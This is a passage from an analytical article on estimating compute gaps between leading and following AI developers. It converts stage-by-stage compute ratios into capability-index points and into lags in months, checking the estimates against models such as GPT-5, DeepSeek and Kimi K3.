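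The difference was large for the factual questions that Yang and colleagues studied. When a verifier picked the right answer, the models often did as well with 16 or 32 attempts before RL as with one or two after it. But with a majority vote over 32 attempts, the starting models improved only slightly, and the RL-trained models did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Asking the starting models to reason step by step helped more than voting, but inconsistently, and less than RL.

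Many real verifiers are useful but imperfect. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones, and the developer submits the first answer the verifier accepts. If 1 per cent of the model's attempts are correct, the submitted answer will be correct only 34 per cent of the time. If RL raises the model's success rate to 10 per cent, the figure rises to 85 per cent. More attempts can't make up this difference, because they produce more false positives along with more correct answers.

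An RL exponent measured on single attempts can therefore be too high for developers that make many attempts and check them, and too low for developers that rely on voting. An analyst should measure the exponent for the leader and the follower with the number of attempts, token limit and verifier that they would use. On programming tasks with thorough tests, the follower may be able to offset part of the leader's tenfold RL advantage by sampling more attempts. On legal advice or business strategy, which are hard to check, it would probably have to improve the model.

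## Calculating the gap and checking it against observed capability

The leader has 4 times the follower's pretraining compute, 10 times its RL compute and 5 times its inference compute per task. The exchange exponents used here for illustration, 0.3 for RL and 0.5 for inference, are close to several published estimates. The RL ratio is then equivalent to 10^0.3, or 2.0 times as much pretraining compute, and the inference ratio to 5^0.5, or 2.2 times as much. Multiplying the three ratios, 4 × 2.0 × 2.2, gives an effective-compute gap of about 18 times.

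That product is too high if the gains from RL and inference overlap. One way to allow for this is to keep only two thirds of each gain on a logarithmic scale, roughly the share that remained in the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues. This reduces the two factors to 1.6 and 1.7, and the gap to about 11. If pretraining limits both developers, extra RL and inference compute adds nothing and the gap is 4.

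| Rule | RL factor | Inference factor | Gap in pretraining alone | Gap in whole budgets | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratios multiplied | 10 | 5 | 200 | 5.8 | 11 |
| Product with exponents | 2.0 | 2.2 | 18 | 5.0 | 9 |
| Two thirds of the RL and inference gains | 1.6 | 1.7 | 11 | 4.7 | 8 |
| Pretraining bottleneck | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

For the product with exponents, the gap in whole budgets is 18^(1/1.8), or about 5, because the exponents add up to 1.8.

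The last column assumes that the follower's compute grows fivefold a year in every stage, that better methods add a further factor of 3 a year in pretraining terms, and that the leader stands still. For the product with exponents, the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 5^1.8 × 3, or about 54, each year, which closes an 18-fold gap in about nine months. Even the 200-fold gap from the raw product closes in only 11 months, because counting RL and inference compute in full also means counting their growth in full. The estimate of almost two years for a 200-fold gap used a growth rate of 15 times a year, which omits the growth in RL and inference compute.

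### Which input moves the result most

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their values in the product with exponents. The exponent ranges come from the published estimates, and the RL range also includes zero in case both developers have reached their ceilings. The range for the pretraining ratio allows for an error of up to 30 per cent in either direction in each developer's count.

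| Input | Range | Gap in pretraining alone | Gap in whole budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL exponent | 0 to 0.67 | 9 to 42 | 4.3 to 5.6 |
| Inference exponent | 0.4 to 0.86 | 15 to 32 | 5.0 |
| Pretraining ratio | 2.2 to 7.4 | 10 to 33 | 3.5 to 7.0 |
| Share of RL and inference gains kept | 0 to 1 | 4 to 18 | 4.0 to 5.0 |

The RL exponent matters most for the gap in pretraining alone, partly because the evidence for it is thin and partly because the RL ratio is the largest of the three. Adding 0.1 to an exponent multiplies the gap by that stage's compute ratio to the power 0.1, which is 1.26 for RL and 1.17 for inference.

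The exponents hardly affect the whole-budget gap. The gap is a weighted average of the ratios 4, 10 and 5 on a logarithmic scale, and the exponents only set the weights, so the main uncertainty is the pretraining count. The exponents would matter more if the ratios were further apart. With an RL ratio of 1,000 instead of 10, raising the RL exponent from 0 to 0.67 would increase the whole-budget gap from about 4 to 23.

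### A short guide to choosing a rule

An analyst usually knows a few facts about the two developers and very little about their exponents. These questions settle most of the choice:

1. What is the task? For mathematics or programming with automatic checks, start with the product and exponents measured on similar problems. For a task that RL barely improves, such as writing fiction, set the RL exponent near zero.
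2. How close is each developer to its RL ceiling? If both are there, leave the RL ratio out. If only the follower is, because its base model is weaker, more RL won't close the gap, so report the gap in whole budgets.
3. Is the inference figure per task? If it describes the whole fleet, use a ratio of 1 until a per-task figure is available. In the running example, this lowers the gap from 18 to 8.
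4. Did the exponents come from models of similar scale? If they came from much smaller ones, report the whole range from the bottleneck to the full product.

An analyst who knows only the three ratios can still say the whole-budget gap probably lies between the smallest and the largest, here 4 and 10. A plain sum of training FLOP is suitable for setting a legal threshold or estimating how many chips a developer needed.

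### Converting a compute gap into index points

The most convenient public measure for checking the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that a single statistical model estimates each AI system's capability, each benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a system scores 50 per cent) and how sharply scores on that benchmark rise around that point. A system therefore gets more credit for a good score on a hard benchmark, and it doesn't need to have taken every test. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

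Comparing this index with a compute gap requires an estimate of how many points a model gains from ten times more pretraining compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 models come close to a controlled test, because Meta released them on the same day and trained them on similar amounts of text. Their compute therefore differs roughly in proportion to their size. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is about 11 points between the first two and about 5 between the last two. The margins of error are wide, especially for the smallest model, so 5 to 11 points is only a rough estimate.

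The frontier trend gives a similar figure. Epoch AI finds the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Dividing this rise by Redwood Research's 1.2 orders of magnitude a year gives about 12 points for each tenfold increase, though this mixes gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference.

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 5 to 11 points, a 4-fold gap implies a lead of 3 to 7 points, an 18-fold gap implies 6 to 14, and a 200-fold gap implies 12 to 25. An observed lead of 20 points would therefore count against the pretraining bottleneck, but a lead of 6 points would fit either a 4-fold or an 18-fold gap.

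### GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2

Few developers publish their compute, so a check on real models must use outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training took 6.6×10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 and 4.2×10^24 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, a ratio of about 16. These totals don't list RL separately or cover inference compute per task. The simplest prediction comes from treating 16 as the pretraining ratio and setting the other two ratios to 1.

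A 16-fold gap is 1.2 orders of magnitude, which predicts a lead of 6 to 13 points. But DeepSeek released its model almost four months after GPT-5, so it had more time to improve its methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the extra time accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which reduces the gap to 11-fold and the predicted lead to between 5 and 11 points. The observed lead is 3.5 points, with a range of 2.3 to 5.2 because of the uncertainty in DeepSeek's score. The prediction is too high, though its lower end falls just within the observed range.

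The table repeats the calculation for three more pairs, without the adjustment for dates. Epoch's table has no compute estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026. The model's technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), gives 49 billion active weights and more than 32 trillion training tokens, so the formula 6 × N × D gives at least 9.4×10^24 FLOP.

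| More compute | Less compute | Compute ratio | Predicted lead, points | Observed lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 | 6 to 13 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 4 to 9 | 0.8 |
| Grok 4 | GPT-5 | 8 | 4 to 10 | −3.1 |
| Grok 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 88 | 10 to 21 | −0.7 |

In every row, the model with more compute did worse than predicted, and in the last two it scored lower than the other model. Those two pairs were deliberately chosen as extreme cases, so the table doesn't show how often such reversals occur. Errors in the compute estimates may explain part of the shortfall in the first three rows, since Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative". Such errors are unlikely to explain the fourth row, because Epoch rates its estimates for Grok 3 and R1 "likely" and "confident", and an 88-fold ratio is too large to attribute to a counting error.

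### Measuring the lag in months

A lag in months is easier to understand than index points, but it has several definitions. scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which measures the time since the frontier first reached the laggard's present level, from the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast of the time the laggard will need to reach the present frontier.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025, but the model's score matches Epoch's trend line for early May, so its backward-looking lag was about seven months. The 3.5-point gap between it and GPT-5 corresponds to only three months of progress at the trend rate. Most of the difference between these two figures comes from the time between the two releases, so treating all seven months as a compute gap would overstate that gap.

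The newest large Chinese model in scaling01's analysis is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary score of 155.5 put it between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Epoch's later score of 157.3 is also between those two models, so the range hasn't changed. The forward-looking estimate was longer: by scaling01's trend lines, a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

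The average gap also depends on which models are compared and over what period. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Another Epoch AI analysis finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be about seven months. Because the frontier advances in jumps, points don't convert neatly to months over a short period, so a careful check should include both.

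Luck can also bias lag estimates. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a score threshold tends to be one that got a lucky result. If evaluators test more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to cross early by chance, which makes the lag look longer.

### Why a mismatch does not refute a rule

The combination rules predict the gap between two developers that use the same methods. Real developers also differ in their methods, so the observed gap is the compute gap multiplied by the ratio of their efficiencies. GPT-5's lead of 3.5 points over DeepSeek-V3.2 corresponds to an effective-compute gap of roughly 2–5x. With a compute ratio of 16, DeepSeek would have had to get 3–8 times as much out of each FLOP as OpenAI did to narrow the gap that far.

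A follower can borrow methods. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, argues that algorithmic secrets leak constantly through published papers, staff who change companies and conversations with the models. It thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

A follower can also distil a leader's model, which transfers some of the benefit of the leader's compute at little cost. According to scaling01, Anthropic has traced such attempts to Chinese companies, but outsiders do not know how much they helped. Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

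Developers can also differ in how skillfully they use compute. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2, because of two architectural changes. If the follower in the running example had this advantage and the leader did not, the gap would shrink from 18 to about 7 with no change in either developer's compute.

Other differences make the observed gap too small. The ECI doesn't adjust for how many tokens a model uses, so a follower can raise its score by using more inference. scaling01 also suspects that American companies have been holding back their strongest models. If so, the lag between released models is smaller than the lag between the developers.

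A fairer test compares models from one developer over a short period, when methods and access to rivals' models barely change. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model and released it less than a month later. Epoch estimates that total training compute rose from 3.4×10^24 to 4.0×10^24 FLOP, for which the summing rule predicts a gain of less than 1 point. The score rose by 6.6 points, from 133.1 to 139.7. Distillation from a rival can't easily explain a jump that large in a month, so this result counts against adding up FLOP as a measure of capability. R1 added both RL and longer chains of thought, and DeepSeek's figures don't separate their effects, so the result doesn't favour any particular exponent.

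### From effective compute to human skill

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed a rough way to convert an effective-compute gap into a difference between what the leader's and the follower's models can do. For AI systems that already match top human experts, he estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute would let a developer run 3 times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better on the scale of human ability in a profession. As an alternative to the standard deviations, he suggests a 20-fold improvement in rank, such as from 2,000th best to 100th.

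Only the last part applies to the leader. Greenblatt is describing software progress, which makes models cheaper and faster to run as well as better. The leader and the follower have the same methods and models of the same size, so the leader gets no extra copies from its lead and uses more compute on each task.

An 18-fold gap is 1.25 orders of magnitude, or 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose the follower's model is as good as the 50,000th best person in a profession of 2 million, which is about 2 standard deviations above the median. The leader's model would then be about as good as the 500th best person, or the 1,200th under the rank version. With a 4-fold gap, it would be about as good as the 6,500th or 8,200th, respectively.

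Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work and gives the 1.2 "huge error bars". Comparing human brain size with IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, and AlphaGo Zero's training curve suggests 2 to 4. He thinks ranks may fit better near the top of the human range and standard deviations beyond it. He also cautions that an AI system's strengths differ from a person's, so it could be far beyond any expert at one part of a job and mediocre at another, and that in some fields being much better than the best human may achieve little extra.

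### Common errors

Ratios of total compute between companies or countries are poor substitutes for the ratios at each stage, though they are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI had 0.6 million. OpenAI had almost three times as much computing capacity, yet SpaceXAI's Grok 4 took about eight times as much compute to train as OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference that year, and according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, most R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs, such as experiments.

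National chip totals are an even poorer proxy for a stage ratio. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 per cent, a ratio of 5. In its scenario, China pools most of its chips in one project with 10 per cent of world compute, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent, a ratio of only 1.5 to 2. China is three to six months behind in that scenario.

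Chip counts can also overstate the compute available for a leading model. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculate that the Ascend chips Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10^28 FLOP a year. But they doubt that this is enough for a leading model, because dozens of developers share the chips, much of the compute goes to inference, and large clusters of Ascend chips have run far below their peak speed.

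Other errors occur later in the calculation. Most leave a sign that an analyst can look for:

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Using a company's or country's total as a stage ratio | All three stages have the same ratio |
| Counting an activity in two stages | The stages add up to more FLOP than the developer's chips could perform |
| Multiplying raw ratios | Ten times more RL always makes the gap ten times larger, even for tasks that RL barely improves |
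| Using the gain from having RL instead of the gain from having more of it | The gap stays the same when the follower's RL compute changes |
| Mixing reference units | The lead in months changes when the gap is restated in whole budgets |
| Converting scores near a benchmark's maximum | A one-point change in a score doubles or halves the gap |
| Relying on benchmarks that favour one developer | A broader index gives a very different lag |

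Kimi K3 illustrates the last error. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, scaling01 puts the model only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI.

### What a credible estimate should state

A reader can check or reuse an estimate only if it includes:

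- the reference unit, such as pretraining compute alone or a whole budget;
- the task or index on which the exponents were measured;
- the date of the models, since both compute and methods change within months;
- the scale of the developers' training runs and of the experiments behind the exponents;
- the combination rule, with its exponents and any discount for overlap;
- a range that covers other plausible rules and exponents as well as errors in the counts.

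For the running example, an analyst could write: "On automatically checked mathematics and programming problems, the follower's October 2026 model would need about 18 times as much pretraining compute to match the leader's model, or about 5 times as much compute in every stage. We multiplied the stage ratios, using exponents of 0.3 for RL and 0.5 for inference. The evidence for these exponents comes mostly from models smaller than the follower's, which was pretrained with 10^26 FLOP. Other plausible exponents and rules for combining the ratios give 4 to 75 times for pretraining alone and 4 to 6 times for every stage. Errors in the pretraining FLOP counts could widen the second range to between 2 and 8 times."
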